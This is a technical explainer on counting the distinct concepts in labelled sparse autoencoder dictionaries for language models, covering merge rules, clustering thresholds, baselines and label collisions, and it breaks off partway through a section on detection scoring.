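# Estimating How Many Distinct Concepts a Labelled Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Contains

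## Latents, labels and directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the activation, and revises it layer by layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, and many of these vectors correspond to something a person can name, such as cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. Each vector belongs to a unit called a latent (often also called a "feature"), and all the latents of one trained autoencoder form a dictionary. There can be millions of latents, too many to inspect by hand, so a second language model usually writes a short text label for each.

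Whoever trains the dictionary chooses the number of latents in advance, but counting the distinct concepts those latents stand for requires a rule for when two of them stand for the same concept. Researchers have tried several such rules, which compare labels, vectors or both.

People want the count mainly because they hope for a complete list of a model's concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the space of a model's possible internal states grows exponentially with the model's size. They saw no way to search or enumerate that space unless it breaks up into independent components that people can understand one at a time. If a dictionary supplied those components, a safety auditor could read through the labels, pick out the latents that concern deception or bioweapons, and check when they fire. If the list were complete, the absence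 of a concept would also be informative. Existing dictionaries fall well short of this. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found latents related to deception and power-seeking in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warned against reading much into this, since a model can know about lies without lying. Their dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% of it may be missing from the list. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the company's interpretability team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, though it still releases them for others to use.

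### The two directions of a latent

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write them as follows, for an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary with $M$ latents:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$. The dot product of this direction with the activation, plus a bias, gives a score, and the function $\sigma$ turns low scores into zero. In Gemma Scope, each latent has its own threshold, set during training, and $\sigma$ keeps scores above the threshold unchanged and replaces the rest with zero. The result, $f_i(x)$, is how strongly latent $i$ fires on that token. A latent's firing pattern consists of the tokens on which it fires and how strongly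 it fires on each.

The second line is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires, scaled by $f_i(x)$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the latents that fire, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. Templeton and colleagues used an older variant that penalises the summed strengths instead of the number of active latents. In their dictionaries, the largest of which has about 34 million latents, fewer than 300 fired on an average token.

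$M$ is normally much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 131,072 latents on 512-dimensional activations. A 512-dimensional space holds at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so the decoder directions in such a dictionary have to overlap. Some overlap between two directions is therefore not a sign that they share a concept.

A latent's encoder direction determines when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it contributes when it does. Lieberum and colleagues initialize the two to be equal, then let them diverge during training. Two latents can therefore have similar decoder directions but fire on different tokens, or the reverse, and comparing only one direction can miss this.

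### From activating text to a label

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each latent in many released dictionaries. One of these dictionaries has 16,384 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model by Google. It decomposes the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Latent 11195 in this dictionary has the published label "references to cats".

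The first step is to run the model and the dictionary over a sample of text and record where the latent fires. The sample here is 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a public corpus. The entry lists the latent's density as 0.177%, which is roughly 8,400 of the sample's 4.7 million tokens.

Next, one sorts the passages by how strongly the latent fires and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Templeton and colleagues print such a list for a latent they call "Golden Gate Bridge". One passage mentions a huge park next to the bridge, another compares a different bridge's colouring to the Golden Gate's, and in a third, travellers must set off to see the bridge before sunset. Some latents are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) shows one that fires on "hot" in "hot cakes", on "socks" in "knock their socks off" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". These tokens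 have nothing in common, so a reader needs the surrounding text to see that the latent tracks idioms.

Researchers then give the top passages to a language model and ask for a description that covers them all. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the common approach. For the cat latent, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote "references to cats". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a different method, wrote a whole sentence about "cats" as a singular or plural noun in general statements and animal-related discussions. Both labels are reasonable, but a program that compares labels letter by letter would treat them as different.

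Some pipelines also use the decoder direction. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into predictions gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the latent promotes the tokens with high scores. For latent 11195, these include "cats" (1.94), several variants of "Cats" and "cat", and "feline" (1.47). In one labelling prompt, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, instructs the labelling model to pick out a few telling tokens, note what the texts share, list the promoted tokens, and then write its explanation.

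The text that the cat latent fires on and the tokens it promotes point to the same concept. The match is less clear for latent 1633 in the layer 16 dictionary of the same model. The labels Neuronpedia lists for it, such as "details and labels" and "sections related to system specifications and job details", describe the text it fires on but not the tokens it promotes, which are almost all colons. The latent presumably fires on the names of fields in forms and lists, where a colon comes next.

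Labels for one latent can also conflict. For latent 1566 at layer 20, Neuronpedia shows four labels by four language models. One label is about the Golden Gate in San Francisco, and the other three are about the word "Golden" in the names of awards, sports teams or other entities. The promoted tokens are mostly noise, but they include "rod" and "retriever", which fit the labels about the word better because they would complete "goldenrod" and "golden retriever". If Neuronpedia had kept only the Golden Gate label, anyone counting concepts by label would have grouped this latent with bridges.

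### The size of the open suites

A suite is a released set of dictionaries that covers many places in a model. The two largest in common use come from Google DeepMind. Both cover three sites in each layer: the residual stream, the output of the attention step (which moves information between tokens), and the output of the MLP (a small network that processes each token separately). In the table, width is the number of latents in a dictionary.

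| Suite | Model | Widths at every layer and site | Further widths at selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | 16K, 65K | 32K to 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers | 16K, 131K | 32K to 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B, 46 layers | none | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, base and chat versions | 16K, 262K | 65K and 1M at four depths |

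Lieberum and colleagues report that the first suite has more than 400 dictionaries and more than 30 million latents, many of which likely overlap. Their table adds up to 431 dictionaries and about 33.9 million latents, counting one dictionary for each combination of width, layer and site. This total includes six dictionaries for a chat version of the 9B model. The developers released several dictionaries per combination, with different levels of sparsity, for over 2,000 in all.

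*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second suite, which is even larger. A single layer of one model contributes about 836,000 latents at one sparsity level, counting both standard widths. Llama Scope, by the OpenMOSS group, is a similar suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia hosts a dictionary of 32,768 latents for that model's layer 4 residual stream and a wider one, of about 131,000, for layer 15.

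### Why the number of latents is not the number of concepts

These totals largely reflect the developers' computing budget and are a poor measure of how many concepts the models have. For example, Gemma Scope includes seven dictionaries of different widths for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They range from 16,384 latents to just over a million and have 2.08 million in total, but they all decompose the same activations.

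Some latents never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens, and found that about 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in that of 4 million and 65% in that of 34 million. This leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so a 32-fold increase in width produced only an elevenfold increase in live latents. The threshold for calling a latent dead is partly a convention. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, suggest that one might count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than 0.01% of tokens. A latent that fired 900 times in ten million tokens would be dead by that standard but alive under Templeton and colleagues' definition. The choice of threshold most affects rare concepts, which may be the ones that matter in a safety audit.

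Live latents can duplicate one another. In the layer 1 dictionary of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia labels latent 4626 "references to cats" and latent 6950 "instances of the word 'cat.'" Anyone counting concepts has to decide whether these are one concept twice, or the animal and the word, and has to make that kind of decision millions of times. Neuronpedia also lists a layer 2 latent under "references to cats", and the label appears again in the layer 12 entry above. Repetition across layers is expected. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a vector that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, and each layer's dictionary can learn it afresh.

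Feature splitting is a different problem, in which a concept that one latent covers in a small dictionary appears as several narrower latents in a larger one. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a latent for apostrophes is replaced by latents for apostrophes in particular contexts. The larger dictionary may be picking up distinctions that the model makes, but the training objective can also produce splits without any such distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two clusters, so there were two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still scored better on the combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of penalty weights. Makelov and colleagues also found a split in a real model, GPT-2 small, which divided a single yes-or-no property among at least ten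 latents. Shi and colleagues know of no study showing that those latents have distinct causal roles.

In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept does not fire on some inputs where the concept is present, because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. The standard example comes from Chanin and colleagues' study of spelling in Gemma 2 2B. They found a latent that fires on words beginning with S and agrees well with a classifier trained to detect such words, but does not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while switching off any other latent had little effect.

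A small calculation, which Shi and colleagues also take from Chanin and colleagues, shows why training leads here. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for a general and a specific concept, and let the specific concept occur only together with the general one. With one latent per concept, both fire at strength 1 when both concepts are present, for a total of 2. Suppose instead that the specific latent has the decoder direction $w_1 + w_2$ and the general latent has the encoder direction $w_1 - w_2$. On an activation $w_1 + w_2$, the general latent scores $1 - 1 = 0$ and does not fire, and the specific latent reconstructs the whole activation alone. Both arrangements reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second reduces the total strength from 2 to 1, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

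Absorption distorts comparisons of latents by direction. These comparisons usually use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two concepts in the example are perpendicular, but after absorption the decoder directions of their latents have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. The cosine similarity of their encoder directions is about −0.71, and the two latents never fire together.

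A dictionary can also have too few latents for the concepts it represents. Shi and colleagues describe hedging, in which a narrow dictionary can reduce its reconstruction error by using one latent for several concepts that tend to occur together. Merging latents afterwards does not separate those concepts.

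## How a similarity measure becomes a count

Most attempts to count concepts begin by scoring pairs of latents for similarity. The score might be the cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions, or between text embeddings of their labels. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. To turn their scores into a number of concepts, a researcher also has to choose a threshold above which two latents are treated as alike, and a clustering procedure that turns the alike pairs into groups. The measure, the threshold and the procedure together form a merge rule, and each group it produces is a concept family.

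A merge rule lowers the count when it puts latents for different concepts into one family (a false merge) and raises the count when it leaves latents for one concept in separate families (a missed merge). The usual summary is the retained share, which is the number of families divided by the number of live latents clustered. If 10,000 live latents end up in 7,000 families, the retained share is 70%.

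### Why a threshold is not enough

"Stands for the same concept" should be a transitive relation. If latents A and B stand for one concept, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. "Has a similarity above 0.9" is not transitive. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived the tightest general guarantee:

$$\cos(A,C) \;\ge\; \cos(A,B)\cos(B,C) - \sqrt{\left(1-\cos^2(A,B)\right)\left(1-\cos^2(B,C)\right)}$$

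With two cosines of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so the two angles can add up to about 52 degrees between A and C, and the cosine of 52 degrees is about 0.62. The guaranteed similarity between A and C falls quickly at lower thresholds, to only 0.28 for two cosines of 0.8. With two cosines of 0.7, A and C can be perpendicular.

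A small example shows how this affects a count. Five decoder directions, A to E, fan out in a plane with 20 degrees between neighbours. The cosine is 0.94 between neighbours, 0.77 between directions two steps apart, 0.50 between those three steps apart, and 0.17 between A and E.

One way to form families is single linkage, which joins two groups if any member of one is similar enough to any member of the other. At a threshold of 0.9, A joins B, B joins C, and so on to E, so all five directions form one family. Complete linkage instead requires every pair within a family to pass the threshold. At 0.9, a family can then hold at most two neighbouring directions, so the five form three families. At 0.7, a family can span 40 degrees, so they form two.

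| Threshold | Families, single linkage | Families, complete linkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the retained share is 20% under single linkage and 60% under complete linkage, with the same directions and similarity measure. Neither grouping is consistent with all the pairwise scores. Single linkage groups A with E although they are nearly perpendicular, an effect known as chaining. Complete linkage separates some neighbours whose cosine is 0.94, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which ones. Complete linkage could equally return {A, B}, {C, D} and {E} or {A}, {B, C} and {D, E}.

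*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies single linkage to a published dictionary for Mistral-7B, linking decoder directions whenever their cosine is at least 0.5 and treating each connected set as a cluster. At that threshold, two directions with a common neighbour can be 120 degrees apart. For each cluster with more than three members, the paper computes how many perpendicular axes are needed to capture 80% of the variance. The median ratio of members to axes is 1.67, so a cluster of ten latents with this ratio would need six axes. The paper interprets this as a sign that several latents share one low-dimensional structure. If they do, it would be reasonable to count the cluster as one concept. But chaining through a series of different concepts could produce a similar ratio, so the ratio alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

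### What each clustering procedure does to the count

Clustering software always returns a number of groups, but how far that number comes from the data varies a good deal.

In k-means, the user sets the count in advance by choosing a number k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each latent to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its latents, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. With k set to 5,000, it will normally return 5,000 families, whether the dictionary has 500 concepts or 15,000. One can run it for many values of k and keep the one with the best quality score, but then the choice of score largely determines the count. The algorithm also assigns every latent to a family, so a latent unlike any other may still be grouped with its nearest neighbours.

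Agglomerative clustering starts with each latent in its own family and repeatedly merges the two closest families until one is left. The resulting tree contains every possible count from the number of latents down to one, and the user gets a particular count by cutting the tree at a chosen level of similarity. Single and complete linkage are two definitions of "closest". Others, such as the average similarity between two families, usually give counts in between. The count therefore depends on the cut and the linkage as well as the data.

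HDBSCAN, a third common choice, looks for regions where points are densely packed. *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) explains that the algorithm gradually raises the density it requires, which causes clusters to split or lose members. Points that drop out become "noise" and belong to no cluster. The user sets the smallest permitted cluster size and a second parameter, min_samples, but does not have to specify a number of clusters or a single cut. According to *Unsupervised Learning Eigenstate Phases of Matter* (2019), a physics paper that uses the algorithm, a higher min_samples makes the clustering more conservative and turns more points into noise.

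The count of concepts depends heavily on how noise points are treated. Suppose HDBSCAN sorts 4,000 of 10,000 live latents into 800 clusters and labels the other 6,000 as noise. Discarding the noise gives a count of 800 concepts, while counting each noise point as its own concept gives 6,800. The second approach seems better suited to counting concepts, since a concept with exactly one latent has no near-duplicates and should come out as noise. In a perfect dictionary, with one latent per concept, every latent would ideally be noise, and discarding the noise would give a count of zero. However, some noise points may be fragments of a concept that lie slightly too far from its other latents to join their cluster, and counting each of them separately makes the total too high.

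### Counts as curves over thresholds

In the five-direction example, single linkage gives one concept at a threshold of 0.93 and five at 0.95. A plot of the number of families against the threshold is therefore more informative than a count at a single threshold. If the curve has a long flat stretch, any threshold within it gives about the same count, which suggests a real gap between duplicates and everything else. If the curve slopes steadily, there is no such gap, and the count depends largely on the choice of threshold.

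Some recent work reports results at several thresholds. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call two decoder directions redundant if their cosine is at least 0.7, and check their main result at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) covers the same range when it removes duplicates from dictionaries for the small language model Pythia-160M and the image-text model CLIP. When its method is trained without a penalty on similar directions, fewer latents count as duplicates as the threshold rises. The full method has no duplicates at any threshold tested.

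A flat curve of this kind is weak evidence about the number of concepts, though, if training penalises similar directions. Such a penalty may push apart two latents that stand for the same concept, and a merge rule based on direction would then retain every latent, including the duplicates.

### Null baselines

A threshold also needs a point of comparison, because a cosine that is unusual for one kind of vector can be ordinary for another. The simplest comparison for decoder directions is with random ones. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the angle between two random directions is close to normally distributed around 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ radians, as *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) recounts. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so cosines between random directions there have a standard deviation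 of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02.

With millions of pairs, the extremes matter more than the typical pair. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived how the smallest and largest angles among many random directions behave. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the highest cosine among all 134 million pairs should be only about 0.12, and for a million directions about 0.15. Having more latents than dimensions does not change this much, because the lowest possible root-mean-square cosine for 16,384 latents is about 0.019, according to a bound that Shi and colleagues review. A merge rule with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore merge no random directions, so any merging it does in a real dictionary reflects some structure.

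That structure can have causes other than shared concepts. Absorption, for instance, can give the latents for two perpendicular concepts a cosine of 0.71. Fitting a sparse autoencoder might also create structure whatever the activations contain. One test is to train an autoencoder in the same way on a copy of the language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, made this comparison in ten pairs of layers. They measured how much the directions interfere with one another under the best linear readout, as a ratio to the theoretical minimum for that number of directions and dimensions. Random directions had a ratio of at most 1.0005. The 40 released decoder matrices they examined, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, had ratios between 1.0055 and 1.2018. Autoencoders trained on the random-weight model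 had ratios between 1.0038 and 1.0065, close to random directions, so the excess in the released dictionaries seems to come mostly from what the model learned.

Their statistic averages over the whole dictionary, so it does not show how many latents a merge rule would join. But the same control would work for counts. One would apply a merge rule to both the real dictionary and a dictionary trained on the random-weight model, then compare the two curves.

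Labels need a different baseline from decoder directions. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) points out that unrelated texts would have cosines near zero if text embeddings were spread evenly over all directions. In practice, embedding models crowd texts into a narrow cone, so unrelated texts can have a large positive cosine that depends on the model. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for unrelated content in sentence vectors from BERT-type models. The developers' page for the embedding model *e5 large* warns that its cosines fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, and attributes this to a setting used in training. A threshold of 0.7 would be very strict for decoder directions, but with *e5 large* it would merge nearly all labels into one family.

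The problem is smaller for some embedding models than for others. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared nineteen models and found that cosine similarity works well for those that spread their variance evenly, including the fine-tuned models commonly used for search. Anyone who merges labels should therefore measure the baseline for the model they use, for example by comparing the embeddings of random pairs of labels from the same dictionary.

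Even a low rate of false matches can make the count badly wrong. Suppose all 16,384 latents stand for different concepts, and only one unrelated pair in 10,000 passes the threshold by accident. That produces about 13,400 false links. If they fall at random, single linkage will join roughly two-thirds of the dictionary into one family and return about 4,000 families, a retained share of 24% when the correct share is 100%. Complete linkage would do better, since groups of three latents in which every pair passes would be very rare, so most false merges would involve only two latents. Real errors are not spread at random, so the exact figures would differ. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's width, so a threshold that is safe for a small dictionary may not be safe for a large one.

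### Effective numbers

Some measures avoid the threshold altogether. Instead of deciding for each pair whether to merge, they summarise how evenly something is distributed over the latents and express this as an equivalent number of equal parts. The most common one is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. If latent $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total, the effective number is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

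Four latents with equal shares have an effective number of 4. If one has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, take $p_i$ to be a latent's share of all activation strength over a sample of text. In a dictionary for one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents fired at least once, but the effective number was 5,600. The effective number is lower because activation is spread unevenly, mostly due to latents that fire rarely or weakly. The formula contains no measure of similarity, so two identical latents with equal activation count as two, and the difference of 15,400 is not a count of duplicates. Bereska and colleagues also distinguish the effective number from the number of interpretable features, noting that a network might have 1,000 such features but an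 effective number of 50. Weighting by activation is a drawback for a safety audit, since rare concepts add little to the count.

Effective rank takes similarity into account by applying the same formula to the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, scaled to add up to 1. Each scaled eigenvalue is the share of the total that lies along one of a set of perpendicular axes, so identical vectors share one axis and count once. For the five directions in the plane, the effective rank is about 1.7. This figure requires no threshold, but it is not a number of families either, and it does not identify which latents belong together.

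The result also depends on which matrix one uses. An effective rank computed from decoder directions cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so for Gemma 2 2B it would be at most 2,304, however wide the dictionary is. This makes it unsuitable for counting concepts if the model has more concepts than dimensions, a possibility that is the main reason for training sparse autoencoders. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses a matrix of how strongly latents fire together. With this matrix, two copies of a latent count once if they always fire together in the same proportion, but two latents that write the same direction on different tokens count separately. The paper uses the figure to compare how varied the combinations of latents are in different kinds of autoencoder, and does not present it as a number of concepts.

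### From a merged count to the model's concepts

Suppose a researcher has settled on a merge rule and finds 9,000 families in a dictionary. To conclude that the model has 9,000 concepts at that layer, one needs an argument along these lines:

1. Every concept the model has at that layer has at least one latent in the dictionary.
2. The merge rule joins two latents exactly when they stand for the same concept.
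3. The result does not depend on which dictionary someone happened to train.

Therefore, the number of families is the number of concepts.

Each family collects all the latents for one concept (premise 2), so there are as many families as there are concepts with a latent. Every concept in the model has a latent (premise 1), so the number of families equals the number of concepts in the model.

Premise 2 also includes the assumption that each live latent stands for exactly one concept. Suppose one latent stood for both cats and bridges. It would share a concept with a latent for cats alone and with a latent for bridges alone, and joining it to both would put cats and bridges into one family. "Shares a concept with" would then not be transitive, just as "has a cosine above 0.9" is not.

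Zhang and Wang set out similar conditions for an ideal dictionary. Each latent should stand for one concept, each concept should have only one latent, and no concept should be missing. If a dictionary met all three conditions and had no unused latents, the number of latents would equal the number of concepts. A merge rule removes the need for each concept to have only one latent, but it doesn't correct for missing concepts or for latents that mix several concepts.

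Premise 2 is stronger than necessary if only the total matters. If missed merges added a hundred families and false merges removed a hundred, the count would still be right. But the families themselves would be wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to use them as a list of what the model represents.

Premise 3 is needed because nobody has the model's full set of concepts. If two dictionaries satisfied the first two premises for the same set, they would have to give the same count. But Zhang and Wang note that for a language model one can observe neither the full set of concepts nor which latents correspond to them, and that whether a latent stands for one concept depends on how finely one divides concepts. Because of feature splitting, a larger dictionary may divide them more finely than a small one, so each could satisfy premises 1 and 2 by its own division and still give a different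 count. The count would then describe the dictionary more than the model. Unlike the other two premises, premise 3 can be tested without a list of the model's concepts, by training more dictionaries on the same activations and applying the same merge rule to each.

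## Latents that share the same label

The simplest merge rule puts two latents in the same concept family if their labels are identical strings. This rule has no threshold to choose. Because identity is transitive, chaining cannot occur, and single and complete linkage return the same families. The concept count is then the number of distinct labels.

This rule wrongly merges different concepts when a label is too broad, and fails to merge latents for the same concept when their labels are worded differently. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studies what happens when many latents have the same label, and calls this descriptive collision. The label can be accurate for every one of those latents and still not identify any of them. Descriptive collision is the reverse of the more familiar problem of one latent with several meanings.

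### The count for 722 labelled latents

McCann used human-written labels from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) for latents in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. McCann's version of the corpus has 722 latents and 235 distinct labels, a retained share of 32.5%. Of the 235 labels, 129 each belong to a single latent. The other 106 cover the remaining 593 latents, so 82.1% of latents share their label with at least one other.

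Eleven labels each cover ten or more latents, and together they account for 40% of the corpus. In the table, a site is a combination of layer and component, such as the MLP output at layer 3.

| Label | Latents | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| plural NPs (noun phrases) | 19 | 7 |
| plural inanimate nouns | 19 | 9 |
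| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| plural subjects | 18 | 5 |
| singular animate nouns | 18 | 10 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| singular subjects | 13 | 4 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |

The size of the corpus is slightly uncertain. McCann gives 470 labelled latents for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, with one duplicate entry. That should leave 746 latents, but the analysis has 722, and McCann does not explain the difference. It has little effect on the retained share, which would be 31.5% if the 24 missing latents all had labels already on the list and 34.7% if each had its own new label.

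McCann also reports a mean family size of 3.07, which is 722 latents divided by 235 labels. This average gives "plural nouns" the same weight as a label that occurs once, so it understates how many latents share a typical latent's label. Averaging over latents instead counts a family of $n$ latents $n$ times, which gives $\sum n^2 / 722$, or about 22. The fifteen largest families contribute 20.2 of this, including 14.1 from "plural nouns". A latent picked at random therefore shares its label with about 21 others on average.

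These figures pool many dictionaries, but only repeats within a dictionary are relevant to how many concepts it contains. Whether same-label latents in different layers stand for one concept is a separate question. There are also many repeats within single dictionaries. The 101 "plural nouns" latents come from 18 sites, and so from at most 36 dictionaries, even if every site occurs in both models. At least 65 of them therefore repeat a label that another latent in the same dictionary already has. The ten "she" latents come from one site, and so from at most two dictionaries.

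### How much a label narrows the choice

Collisions limit how much a label helps identify a latent. Identifying one latent chosen at random from the 722 takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits, or about nine and a half yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of candidates. If the label is known and $n$ latents share it, identifying the right one still takes $\log_2 n$ bits, which is zero for a unique label and 6.66 for "plural nouns".

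To get the average number of bits still needed, one weights each label $a$ by the share of latents that have it. With $n_a$ latents under label $a$ and $N$ latents in total,

$$H(F \mid A) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a = 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

where $F$ is the latent and $A$ its label. The label therefore supplies $9.50 - 2.85 = 6.65$ bits, or 70% of what is needed. About a third of the shortfall (0.93 bits) comes from "plural nouns" alone.

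If the 235 labels were equally common, they would supply 7.88 bits. They supply 6.65 bits, and since $2^{6.65}$ is about 100, they are as informative as 100 labels that each covered the same number of latents. This effective number gives little weight to labels with only one latent, so 235 is more relevant for counting concepts. The 2.85 bits of uncertainty that remain after reading a label are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents, since $2^{2.85}$ is about 7.2.

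### Where the 722 latents came from

Marks and colleagues labelled the latents involved in particular behaviours because they wanted to explain how the models produce them. They did not choose these latents to represent a whole dictionary, so the retained share of 32.5% is not good evidence that a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 5,300 concepts.

One such behaviour is choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. A model should prefer "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". To test whether a latent contributes to this, one can run the model on "The teacher", replace the latent's activation with its activation on "The teachers", and measure how far the preference shifts towards "are". Marks and colleagues estimate this effect from gradients, because running the experiment for every latent would take too long. They keep the latents whose estimated effect exceeds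 a threshold and call the resulting network a circuit.

The paper describes labelled circuits for four kinds of subject-verb agreement and for a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. For Pythia, it adds two behaviours that a clustering algorithm picked out: continuing a numbered sequence and predicting "to" before a verb. The classifier's training data contained only male professors and female nurses, and many of the latents in its Pythia circuit detect gendered pronouns or names. These tasks account for the labels in the table, all of which concern grammatical number except "she". In each model, the agreement circuit for sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb ("The athlete that the managers like") shares over 85% of its latents with the circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase there ("The secretaries near the cars").

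The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues used have about 1.9 million latents, so McCann's corpus covers roughly one in 2,600. Selecting latents for their effect on a few behaviours should make repeated labels much more common than in a random sample of the same size. Comparing the two models supports this. McCann finds that labels supply 61.8% of the bits needed to identify a latent in Gemma and 80.9% in Pythia, which corresponds to roughly 45 equally common labels for Gemma and 90 for Pythia. Gemma is the larger model, so it is very unlikely to have half as many concepts. McCann attributes the difference to more of the Gemma latents coming from the same conceptual region, and Gemma also lacks the two extra behaviours.

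A small sample can also understate repetition. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 latents contained every concept exactly ten times, all correctly labelled. The true retained share would be 10%, but a random sample of 722 latents would include about 594 different labels, a share of 82%, because most copies of each concept would fall outside the sample. The corpus has one feature that lowers its retained share relative to a whole dictionary and another that raises it, and there is no good way to tell how far they offset each other.

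The size of the largest family also depends on how many latents were labelled. Marks and colleagues set the thresholds by hand to keep the number of latents manageable. Their Gemma circuit for sentences with a relative clause has 223 nodes, some of which represent reconstruction error rather than latents, and it accounts for only 21% of the model's performance on the task. A lower threshold would have included more latents, many of them presumably also about plural nouns.

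Finally, the labelled latents are easier to interpret than most. Volunteers from a community of AI safety researchers rated the interpretability of Pythia latents from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 52.8, those with the largest effects on agreement averaged 62.3, and those with the largest effects on the classifier averaged 81.5. For Gemma, Marks and colleagues left out latents that fire mainly on the marker at the start of a text, because they could not interpret them. A whole dictionary would include many latents that are hard to interpret, and these could receive the same vague label for reasons that the corpus does not show.

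### Whether machine labels collide more often

McCann expects, without having measured it, that language models give different latents the same label at least as often as human labellers do. McCann argues that automated pipelines are given fewer examples per latent and use a narrower range of descriptions.

Machine labels may, however, be identical less often than human ones. A small team that labels hundreds of latents for one project will tend to settle on stock phrases, but nothing makes a language model reuse its wording when it labels each latent separately. On Neuronpedia, for instance, GPT-4o mini labelled one latent in Gemma 2 2B "the plural form of nouns" and another "plural forms of nouns". Exact matching counts these as two concepts, so machine labels could yield a higher count than human ones even if they are vaguer.

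McCann also argues that short labels inevitably collide because there are far fewer short phrases than latents, but the collisions seem to come more from how people choose labels than from a shortage of possible ones. The labels in the corpus average 2.98 words, and 73% have three words or fewer. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences. Most are meaningless, but a dictionary of 16,384 latents needs only a tiny fraction of them.

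### Why the usual score misses collisions

Pipelines that label latents automatically often check the labels with detection scoring. A language model judge reads a label and a passage and predicts whether the latent fires on that passage. The score reflects how often the judge is right across a mix of passages where the latent fires and passages where it does not.

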